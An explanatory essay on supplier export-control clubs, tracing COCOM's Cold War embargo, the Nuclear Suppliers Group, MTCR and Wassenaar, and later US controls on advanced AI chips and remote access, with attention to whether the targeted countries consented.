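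European governments considered Reagan's sanctions order illegal and told their companies to fulfil the contracts. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act, a blocking law, to forbid several companies from complying with the order. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The British were also angry that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union. By Martin's argument, this was a poor way to recruit partners, because Washington was asking European manufacturers to bear a cost that it spared American farmers. The sanctions had little effect on the Soviet Union, and Reagan lifted them in November 1982.

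Washington had tried something similar in November 1962, when it persuaded NATO to ban sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. It went through NATO rather than COCOM because it knew Britain would refuse. West Germany forced its companies to cancel their contracts, Britain ignored the ban, and the Soviet Union completed the pipeline about a year late.

COCOM became stricter during the 1982 dispute. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members had agreed to stop granting exceptions for embargoed goods going to the Soviet Union. In January 1982 they held their first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. By 1985 they had added machine tools, robotics and chip-making equipment to the list and ended a ten-year argument over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones. According to the National Academies panel, COCOM recovered because the allies had quarrelled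 over the scope and methods of control but not over its purpose.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987

In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, broke COCOM's rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter propellers, which helped Soviet submarines escape detection by NATO. The sales became public in 1987.

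Toshiba had previously turned the Soviet buyers down. Lind and Mastanduno write that it reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling them similar machines. The French government excused those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" COCOM's limits and that COCOM "did not work very well". COCOM was poorly equipped to detect this kind of undercutting between members because it depended on exporters to report their sales and on governments to submit those reports. The CIA considered this perhaps the greatest limit on COCOM's effectiveness.

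COCOM's agreement had no legal force and it could not impose penalties, so national governments imposed them. Japan tightened its export law in 1987. In 1988 the US Congress imposed three-year bans on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, and on federal purchases from their parent companies. Access to the American market thus became another means of enforcing the agreement.

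### Did the embargo work?

If COCOM's aim was to prevent the Soviet Union from being a dangerous military rival, it failed for four decades. It may have done better at preserving the West's technological lead. Philip Hanson, who wrote a detailed study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo "probably" slowed Soviet military progress. Maurice Mountain, who had directed export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

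The Defense Department later used documents from a Soviet source to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. This is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate of the lead in 1978, which is no higher than the department's figure for the mid-1980s. Officials with a stake in the controls produced both figures, so neither is a reliable measure of what the controls achieved.

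The Soviet Union obtained much of its Western technology through theft, which an agreement among suppliers not to sell does little to stop. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had acquired about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy did more than COCOM to hold the country back. Factory managers risked missing their quotas if they adopted a new process. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, its technology was outdated. If this is right, the Soviet Union would have lagged even under a much weaker embargo.

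### What it cost

The best-known estimate of the cost appears in the National Academies' 1987 study. In *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, the consultant William Finan calculated that American controls cost the US economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985.

The largest part, $5.9 billion, was lost exports to other Western countries. Finan started with analytical instruments because the allies largely shared the controls on these goods, but American officials had first loosened and then tightened their interpretation of them. Trade data from this period suggested that stricter American practice reduced exports by between 7% and 12%. Finan applied a 10% rate to all goods that needed individual licences for sale to COCOM countries other than Canada. He raised this rate for other Western destinations, using a score based partly on interviews.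 He halved it for exports under bulk licences and assumed a tenth of it for goods that needed no licence application.

Another $1.4 billion came from lost sales to the Soviet bloc. Finan assumed that, without the controls, American companies would have won about 10% of the market for goods that needed no individual approval, which was half their share of world trade in manufactures. Paperwork, refused licences, reduced research spending and lost profits made up the remaining $2 billion. He calculated the job losses by multiplying the lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion dollars.

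Most of the total therefore depends on the experience of one industry. Finan presented it as an order-of-magnitude estimate and thought it too low because it left out long-term costs. But some of his choices push the figure up. He added lost research spending and lost profits to lost sales, which counts some of the money twice because both would have come out of those sales. The Congressional Research Service (2000) notes that the real cost to the economy is the lost gains from trade, which are usually a fraction of lost sales.

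Finan was measuring what American companies lost because their government was stricter than its partners, so his figure is also a poor guide to the cost of COCOM itself. He wrote that identical controls everywhere would have had very little competitive effect. One example of a loss from stricter American controls began in 1978, when President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the next year, but the contract eventually went to a French company.

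In *Balancing the National Interest*, the full study, the panel similarly concluded that controls suppliers developed and applied together were an appropriate response to Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology. It wanted the United States to relax controls on trade among Western countries and build a common barrier around them. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* (1987), Richard Perle, the Defense Department official in charge of export controls, suggested that the study's drafters cared more about business profits than national security. The panel's chairman was a former director of the National Security Agency, and its members included a former defence secretary and technology executives.

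Supporters of strict controls pointed to a larger figure. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. But the Soviet Union acquired this technology while the controls were in force, so the estimate does not show how much the controls saved.

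### Why it ended

In 1987 the National Academies panel predicted that the allies would differ fundamentally over trade with the East only if they disagreed sharply about the Soviet Union under its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Within four years the Warsaw Pact was breaking up. In 1991 COCOM agreed on a new "core list" and continued to ease controls on Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A White House statement in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) cites as reasons the collapse of the Pact and the three countries' agreements not to let Western technology reach the Soviet Union.

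These agreements were the closest any of COCOM's targets came to consenting. They resembled the earlier arrangements with neutral countries. The three governments signed them while leaving the Soviet bloc, and gained easier access to Western technology but no vote on the list.

Support for the remaining controls was weakening too. The National Academies' *Elements of a New Response* (1991) found this especially true of unsophisticated dual-use goods with little military value. It proposed that COCOM approve sales of listed goods by default, provided it could verify how the buyer used them.

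The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. In November 1993 COCOM's members agreed to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994. The members kept many of its restrictions in their national rules until the Wassenaar Arrangement, which included Russia, replaced COCOM in 1996.

The spread of technology to other suppliers and complaints from exporters had been weakening COCOM since at least the 1970s, and they help explain why few governments fought to save it. But COCOM had survived these pressures before, along with the end of large-scale American aid and repeated violations by its own members. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment predicted that Western Europe would support an embargo on military technology as long as it saw the Soviet Union as a threat. COCOM ended a little over two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

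The target countries' objections played no formal part in COCOM's decisions. China faced stricter controls than the Soviet Union until 1957 and the same controls after that. In 1985 COCOM agreed to process exception requests for China more quickly, because its members had come to see China as less of a threat. China's policies had helped to change their minds, but China had no right, by treaty or otherwise, to demand a review.

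## Whom do today's supplier clubs bind?

When COCOM closed in 1994, three other supplier clubs already existed. Nuclear exporters had formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975. The Australia Group, for chemical and biological goods, followed in 1985, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996. SIPRI describes all four as informal groups that decide by consensus. Their controls name no target country, whereas COCOM existed to embargo a particular bloc.

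None of the four is legally binding, so each member government can still approve a sale. The clubs differ in what members owe each other before a sale, and in whether the buyer's country has signed a treaty that supports the restriction.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile Technology Control Regime | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding event | India's nuclear test, 1974 | Agreement among seven Western powers, 1987 | End of COCOM, 1994 |
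| Members | 48 | 35 | 42 |
| Lists | Nuclear goods; related dual-use items | Missiles, large drones and their parts | Conventional arms; dual-use items |
| Changes to the rules | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| If another member has refused the sale | Consult that member before approving | Consult that member before approving | Report the approval afterwards |
| Treaty signed by buyers' states | NPT | None | None |

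### From the Zangger Committee to the NSG

Nuclear suppliers first coordinated their exports under the NPT. Article III makes certain exports conditional on safeguards, and the Zangger Committee settled which ones. *India's NSG Membership* (Biswas 2015), a paper in favour of admitting India to the NSG, explains that the Committee drew up a "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it to a non-nuclear state triggers IAEA safeguards there. The Committee also worked out the conditions that suppliers would attach to these exports.

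France was a major nuclear exporter, but it had not joined the NPT and so was not on the Committee. In 1974 the French company SGN signed a contract to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to Biswas, the plant could have yielded 100 to 200 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. The IAEA counts 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb.

India's test in May 1974 exposed another weakness. India had not signed the NPT either, so the test broke no promise under the treaty. The United States and Canada maintained that India had violated its separate agreements with them by using materials they had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, seven suppliers began meeting in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The seven were convinced that the NPT alone would not stop the spread of nuclear weapons,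 according to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2017), which is based partly on interviews with officials who took part in the group.

The authority to set nuclear export rules thus passed from the Committee, which interpreted the NPT, to the NSG, which could go beyond it. The NSG's list and conditions were stricter, and its members did not have to belong to the NPT. Soon after joining, France cancelled the Pakistani contract and dropped similar plans elsewhere. Biswas credits the NSG for this, though the United States was also pressing France directly.

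The members drafted their first guidelines in a few weeks, published them in 1978 and did not meet again until 1991. They left unresolved a proposal to supply only states that put their whole nuclear programme under safeguards. Tadeusz Strulak, a Polish diplomat who chaired the group in 1992, blamed the gap on some members' commercial and political interests.

The Soviet Union was COCOM's main target and also a founding member of the NSG. This worked because both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, including their own allies. A former American participant told Hibbs that the two sides had agreed to keep their rivalry out of the group. In one case, a West German exporter used false declarations to send India and Pakistan Soviet heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Officials in Ukraine were also shipping heavy water abroad in quantities just below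 the 1,000 kg at which the suppliers' controls began. Moscow cracked down on the officials, and Washington urged West Germany to close the loopholes in its export law.

In March 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, advised against admitting more countries to the NSG. He feared that a larger group would give the Soviet Union a direct view of Western suppliers' dealings with their customers.

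### The 1992 rule and its exceptions

In 1992 the NSG adopted a condition it had left out in the 1970s, requiring non-nuclear buyers to have "full-scope" safeguards, meaning IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Until then, a member could sell a reactor to a non-nuclear state as long as the reactor and its fuel were under safeguards, even if the buyer's other nuclear activities were not.

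Non-nuclear members of the NPT had already accepted such safeguards under Article III, so the rule added no new obligation for them. It mainly affected states outside the treaty, above all India, Pakistan and Israel. Hibbs writes that the rule in effect linked the NSG to the NPT, which was possible only because France, the last NSG member outside the treaty, joined the NPT that year. From then on, the club's central condition for a sale was one that most buyers' governments had accepted by treaty.

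The rule had two exceptions. It did not apply to agreements made before 3 April 1992 or, for suppliers that joined later, before they joined. Members could also supply items essential for the safe operation of an existing plant. Russia used both exceptions to trade with India. It argued that a 1988 agreement covered the new power reactors it wanted to sell. The United States asked for evidence that the agreement had included a commercial contract for these reactors, but Russia provided none and went ahead.

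In 2001 Russia invoked the safety exception to send fuel to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, India. Almost every other member thought the exports broke the guidelines, and Russia suspended supply in 2004. It resumed supply in 2006 with little opposition, by which time the United States was seeking its own nuclear deal with India.

### The exemption for India

The American deal with India, announced in 2005, could take effect only if the NSG waived the full-scope rule. Washington first considered proposing criteria for India to meet, but then joined France and Russia, which also hoped to sell India nuclear equipment, in insisting on an exception for India alone, with no criteria. Hibbs suggests they may have feared that Israel and Pakistan would meet any published criteria and demand the same treatment.

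Several members objected or had reservations. The United States put diplomatic pressure on them, and in September 2008 the group granted the exemption by consensus. Any member, including India's rival China, could have blocked it. Hibbs thinks China may have let the exemption pass because it would weaken the rule and reduce opposition to China's own sales to Pakistan.

When China joined the NSG in 2004, it told the other members that it would keep supplying fuel for two reactors it had already sold to Pakistan at Chashma. Biswas writes that it also assured them it would export no others. In 2010 China announced two more reactors for the same site and said that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. It gave the group no proof, as Russia had given none for its sales to India. The United States formally disputed the claim, but the reactors went ahead, and China later began building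 more in Karachi.

*The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2011) reports on a workshop where 75 experts, including officials from 30 member governments, discussed these cases. Some thought that negotiating criteria for a Pakistani exception would take too much effort just to stop a small amount of trade. The experts disagreed over whether the Indian exemption was a single exception or the start of a policy of bringing in every nuclear supplier, including those outside the NPT.

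The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India weakened the link between the group's rules and the buyers' consent, because it let India import nuclear goods without the full-scope safeguards that NPT members without nuclear weapons had accepted. Most NPT members had no vote on the exemption because they do not belong to the group.

### India's application to join

India still has no seat in the NSG. President Obama announced American support for its membership in November 2010. In a paper circulated to the other members the following May, his government pointed out that the group's procedures list NPT membership as a factor to consider when admitting a country, and argued that it was not a requirement.

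Biswas goes further and argues that NPT membership is a poor sign of a country's commitment to non-proliferation. France took part in the NSG for about 17 years before joining the treaty, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a treaty member. He says that India has strict export controls and that admitting it would bring its nuclear exports, which Article III of the treaty does not cover, under the group's rules. This last argument is his strongest, because a supplier club works better if it includes all the main suppliers. But he considers India only as a seller, while the governments that objected also saw it as a buyer that had refused the terms others accepted.

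Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were prominent among these objectors. They have modest nuclear industries and no nuclear power stations, and they see the NPT as the basis of all nonproliferation policy. Hibbs describes this as a return to the starting point, since the founders formed the club because they thought the treaty was inadequate.

China's objections to India joining the NSG changed over time. In 2015 it would not support India while Washington opposed China's own admission to the MTCR. Later it insisted that India join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, which would mean giving up its weapons. Some participants and senior Indian diplomats told Hibbs that the real reason was rivalry with India. In 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former NSG chairman, got India to agree in principle not to block Pakistan's admission later. The United States pressed hard for a decision before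 Obama left office, but China still refused.

The consensus rule that keeps India out of the NSG also makes the group's existing restrictions hard to remove. In 2011 the NSG limited its members to exporting uranium enrichment equipment only to parties to the NPT. India later tried to buy such equipment from France, which refused because of this condition. India has told other suppliers that it would seek to remove the condition if it joined, but every member would have to agree.

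The group has been willing to ask only so much of buyers. In the same 2011 revision, members considered requiring buyers to have an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider powers. Many members wanted the requirement, but the group did not adopt it. It would have made an optional commitment a condition of trade.

### Missiles: a club with no treaty behind it

The United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan announced the MTCR in April 1987. They wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and later included missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons. The regime now has 35 members.

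Its guidelines divide goods into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with their main subsystems, such as rocket stages and engines. The founders chose 500 kg as the approximate weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km as a distance that would matter strategically in a small region. Because a lighter load allows a longer flight, the guidelines classify a system by what it is capable of carrying and how far. A missile advertised as carrying 350 kg for 400 km therefore belongs in Category I if it could also carry 500 kg for 300 km.

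Members apply a "strong presumption" of denial to exports in Category I, whatever the buyer's stated purpose. They may make rare exceptions, with formal assurances from the buyer's government, but have agreed never to export factories for Category I systems. Category II contains less capable systems and a long list of dual-use parts and materials, which members consider case by case. Members tell each other when they refuse an export and are expected to consult before supplying what another member has refused.

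A rocket that launches satellites falls under the same presumption of denial, because its stages could also propel a ballistic missile. A country that wants one for its space programme cannot gain a claim to the technology by accepting inspections, as it can under the NPT, because there is no missile equivalent of IAEA safeguards. No global treaty forbids it to own ballistic missiles either. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to control exports of the means of delivering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it does not require them to follow the MTCR's thresholds.

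The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 is the closest thing to a general agreement on missiles. More than 140 states have subscribed to it, including many that make no missiles. They promise to show restraint in developing and testing ballistic missiles, to make annual declarations about their programmes and to announce launches in advance. The Code is a political commitment, does not cover cruise missiles and contains no control list. Subscribers have therefore agreed to be open about their missiles, but not to let others deny them missile technology. China, Iran and North Korea have not subscribed. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026) reports that delegates at that year's annual meeting were concerned about the continued spread of ballistic missiles and their use in several conflicts.

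MTCR members have interpreted their own rules loosely when it suited them. Hibbs writes that the United States and others stretched the rules so that Brazil, Ukraine and South Korea could join without ending their development of offensive missiles. Members had decided early on that publishing admission criteria would be impractical. Soon after joining in 1995, Russia was accused of breaking the guidelines by exporting to India and Iran. France's sale of the Storm Shadow cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates was one of several sales that raised doubts about members' compliance. The regime has no body that could rule on such disputes.

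Drones have tested the MTCR's rules most. The 1987 thresholds treat a large, reusable surveillance drone like a cruise missile but exempt crewed aircraft. China, which is outside the MTCR, sold armed drones to Middle Eastern countries that could not get American ones. The United States tried for about two years to persuade the other members to relax the rule for slower drones. When they failed to agree, it announced in July 2020 that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. In September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. This removed the presumption of denial for large drones in American practice.

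The other members had not agreed to this change, and the text of the guidelines stayed the same. But a government that reinterprets a political commitment breaks no law, and its partners can do little except complain or follow its example. India needed consensus in the NSG to get its exemption, whereas Washington gave itself the drone exception. The difference lies mainly in how governments chose to proceed, since the formal rules of both clubs are equally non-binding. Russia and China also relied on their own readings of the NSG's rules when they sold reactors to India and Pakistan, respectively.

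### Wassenaar: no veto over sales

The Wassenaar Arrangement began with 33 member states and now has 42, including Russia, India, Turkey, Mexico and South Africa, but not China. Its munitions list has 22 categories of military goods, according to *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026), a speech by the head of the Arrangement's secretariat. The dual-use list covers civilian technology such as electronics, computers, sensors and lasers. To join, a state must make or export such goods and maintain strong export controls. It must also belong to or follow agreements such as the NPT, the MTCR and the treaty banning chemical weapons, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

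In COCOM, one member's objection could formally block another's sale to a target country. The founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) removed this power and leaves every licensing decision to the exporting state. Members report refusals to one another, but a refusal does not oblige the others to refuse similar sales. A member that approves a sale of certain dual-use goods should inform the others within 60 days if another member has refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years.

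Suppose a Dutch company applies to sell a sensitive laser to a buyer outside the club, and the Dutch government refuses. A company in another member state can apply the next day to make the same sale. Its government may approve the sale without consulting the Dutch government and report the approval two months later, after the laser has left. Neither club forbids the sale, but under the NSG's rule for dual-use goods, the second government would have agreed to consult the Dutch government before deciding, giving it a chance to object.

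Wassenaar's rule is looser because of its membership. COCOM's members were mostly allies facing a common adversary, while Wassenaar includes Russia, which would have been unlikely to join a club that gave the United States a veto over its arms sales. Wassenaar's founders wanted to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons, an aim vague enough for all of them to accept. The WTO notes that they also promised not to impede "bona fide civil transactions".

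Wassenaar's members still set its control lists by consensus, so any member can veto the addition of a new item, though it cannot veto a partner's sale.

### The deadlock since 2022

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used this power to block new entries. SIPRI reports that Russia has done the same in the NSG and the MTCR. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) lists quantum technology, advanced semiconductor manufacturing tools and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) among the items on which Wassenaar members could not agree. Adding a technology to the list was slow even before the deadlock. It can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS.

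Members still agree on some changes despite the deadlock. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that in December 2025 they revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lighting systems because these no longer had military significance. The statement mentions no new controls on quantum computers or chip-making tools, and no dispute about them. Members can apparently still maintain the existing lists, but not extend them to the technologies that matter most to the United States and its allies.

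The United States, until recently the leading member of all four clubs, has also weakened cooperation, as Russia has. SIPRI cites reports that in March 2025 the Commerce Department restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced their contact with foreign governments.

### Parallel lists

Governments responded to Russia's vetoes by adopting the blocked controls separately. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and others introduced or tightened national controls on technologies such as semiconductors and quantum computers. This caused problems within the EU, where goods move freely across internal borders. Valdis Dombrovskis, then the European Commission's vice-president for trade, warned that a company could move a product from a member state that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there.

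The EU therefore added a "500 series" to its common list, effective 15 November 2025. According to Pillsbury, the series covers items that Wassenaar members could not agree on but that have broad support in the EU and among its partners. They include quantum technology, chip-making equipment, advanced computing, certain coatings and materials, additive manufacturing and some life-science tools. Britain scheduled a similar series for 16 December 2025. The British, EU and American lists overlap, but their technical limits differ, so exporters still have to check each one.

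The Commission proposed a further expansion in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the proposal adds some advanced computing chips and equipment for cleaning silicon wafers and for making and inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chip production. The changes were to take effect after two months of scrutiny by the Council and the European Parliament. The Commission said the update included "additional commitments accepted by EU Member States within the Wassenaar Arrangement", besides the decisions the clubs had taken in 2025. These commitments are probably proposals that EU governments supported at Wassenaar but that did not win consensus.

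The EU may still be presenting the 500-series controls as part of its work at Wassenaar, although Wassenaar as a whole has not adopted them. Doing so could help governments explain the controls to exporters and trading partners, but the controls have legal force because the EU has legislated for them. A country refused a listed tool cannot point to any decision in which Russia, India or the other non-European members of Wassenaar took part.

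### "Wassenaar minus one"

In January 2024, American and EU officials discussed a more formal solution called "Wassenaar minus one", a club that would work without Russia. CSIS describes three ways to do this.

Wassenaar's other members could try to expel Russia, but the Arrangement has no procedure for this, and all 42 members, including Russia, would have to agree. An attempt might also alienate other members and cause the club to lose several states.

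They could also leave and found a new regime. But many countries refer to the Wassenaar lists in their own laws, so closing the old club could disrupt controls that still work. European governments also worry that Washington would want a new club to target China openly, which would put their trade with China at risk.

The remaining option is to keep Wassenaar and coordinate new controls outside it. In September 2024 BIS, the American licensing office, created an exception that lets exporters send certain advanced goods without a licence to countries with equivalent controls. Nine European countries, Japan and Australia qualified for at least some of 24 technologies. Experts cited by CSIS regard this system as the future of export controls and as effectively a multilateral regime. SIPRI sees more value in the existing clubs, noting that proposals to replace them have gained little support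 and that Wassenaar still gives governments a place to discuss controls they later adopt separately.

More governments have lost influence than the phrase "Wassenaar minus one" suggests. India, Turkey, Mexico and South Africa each have a veto over changes to the Wassenaar list, but none of them is among the eleven. The United States has one vote among 42 in Wassenaar, whereas under the new system BIS alone decides which foreign controls are equivalent to its own. CSIS expects that the United States may return to applying its rules abroad without other governments' agreement if they do not adopt equivalent controls.

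### Lists that apply outside the clubs

The clubs' lists also affect states that have never joined. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's, and Wassenaar's secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. Molnár calls the lists "a public good" that any country may use. An outside government chooses whether to copy a list, but it has no part in writing the entries. It may adopt one partly to get easier access to Western technology.

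In other cases, states have less choice. UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea have referred to the NSG's control lists. Every UN member had to apply those sanctions, so the Security Council gave the NSG's lists legal force against those two countries. Because Resolution 1540 prescribes no list, many governments look to the clubs for one. Some countries in the Non-Aligned Movement have criticised the resolution and tried to influence the NSG's rules through sympathetic members. A diplomat told Hibbs that there was now a "feedback loop" from outside states that use the guidelines and want a say in their future contents.

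A buyer's position depends on the club. When NSG members refuse nuclear equipment to a non-nuclear NPT state because it will not accept full safeguards, they are enforcing a treaty obligation that the state accepted. The treaty gives them less support when they refuse because of their own suspicions or add a dual-use item to their list. The buyer can at least appeal to Article IV, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology. A state that cannot buy a satellite launcher or a quantum computer has no comparable text to cite, and it has not agreed to go without one unless it belongs to the club concerned.

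China belongs to the NSG, where it can block India's admission and any rule it dislikes. It applied to join the MTCR and Wassenaar in the 2000s, but the applications stalled because existing members doubted its record on missile and weapons-related exports. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), many in China now regard Wassenaar as hostile and humiliating, and their resentment has helped drive the country's efforts to make its own defence technology.

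## Did the countries affected by US chip controls agree to them?

The United States created its AI chip controls outside the four supplier clubs. These export rules cover advanced AI processors, access to them and the equipment that makes them. China, the main target, never agreed to go without the chips. The rules also bind companies in Taiwan, where factories make the chips, and in Southeast Asia, where data centres house many of them. The governments there had no vote on the rules, but several in Southeast Asia have helped Washington enforce them. Malaysia went further and signed a promise to align with American export controls, though the promise has apparently never taken effect.

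### How a US rule reaches a chip in Malaysia

If a factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip for an American designer and ships it directly to a data centre in Malaysia, the sale may need an American licence even though the chip never enters the United States.

The United States claims authority over sales of foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule, which requires a US licence for certain goods made abroad with US technology or tools. The rule covers a chip if it is the direct product of listed American software or technology, or if the equipment used to make it is. Advanced chip factories depend heavily on American tools, so moving production abroad does not avoid the rule. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added more controls of this kind in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. According to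 Morrison Foerster, the version of the rule for advanced chips applies to every destination.

The exporter then checks the chip's performance against the control list. If the chip is on the list, a sale to Malaysia now needs a licence, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires a licence for any buyer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) dates this test to 17 November 2023 and confirms that it applies wherever the buyer is located. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese, and BIS refuses the licence by default.

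Finally, the exporter has to consider who will use the chips. It needs a licence even for a Malaysian-owned data centre if it knows that the centre will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The Taiwanese factory must also presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise by a method BIS accepts. In November 2026 BIS allowed fewer methods for some chip designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. Neither Taiwan's government nor Malaysia's has a formal role in any of these decisions.

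### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). A second round in October 2023 introduced the headquarters test and extended licensing to more countries through which chips might reach China.

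In January 2025, in the last days of President Biden's term, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers, and controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives as one reason that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Morrison Foerster writes that partners, allies and industry had protested. Foreign governments therefore seem to have had some influence on American policy, although they could not formally block it.

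The Diffusion Rule had absorbed the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into its own worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters no longer knew whether they still needed licences to sell to Chinese-owned companies outside China (Crowell & Moring 2026). BIS waited until 31 May 2026 to tell them that they did, and that the test had never lapsed. Its guidance let bona fide data centres keep using the chips they already had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the intervening year as an opening that the Commerce Department itself had created, and reports that nobody knows how many chips went through it.

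According to Baker McKenzie (2026), GAO found that BIS had not completed the required notices to Congress and the head of GAO for the non-enforcement policy. BIS did not formally repeal the Diffusion Rule until November 2026.

The next reversal favoured China itself. In January 2026 the United States moved to case-by-case review of exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps total shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones.

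This relaxation applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. This is hard to explain if the aim was to limit Chinese companies' computing power. One possible reason is that the volume cap and the testing requirement are easier to enforce when every chip leaves from American territory.

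### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent time on one abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls.

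The immediate background was the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Chinese companies computing power in Southeast Asian data centres. American authorities are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. Soon afterwards, on 15 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that it described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The next day President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back over Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

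The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sets its effective date as 19 November, the day of its publication in the Federal Register, although ABC News reported that it took effect immediately.

The remote-access control requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or the embargoed countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The H200 rates below 21,000 units, so it would take more than 570 of them to reach the threshold. BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads, so an operator cannot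 stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among such sites.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. But the rule lacks the usual exemption for foreign goods with only a small share of American content, so the control still applies when a covered chip goes into a foreign-made server.

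Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements are contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion have grounds for complaint, although BIS had warned in May 2025 that letting Chinese AI models use American chips could have consequences.

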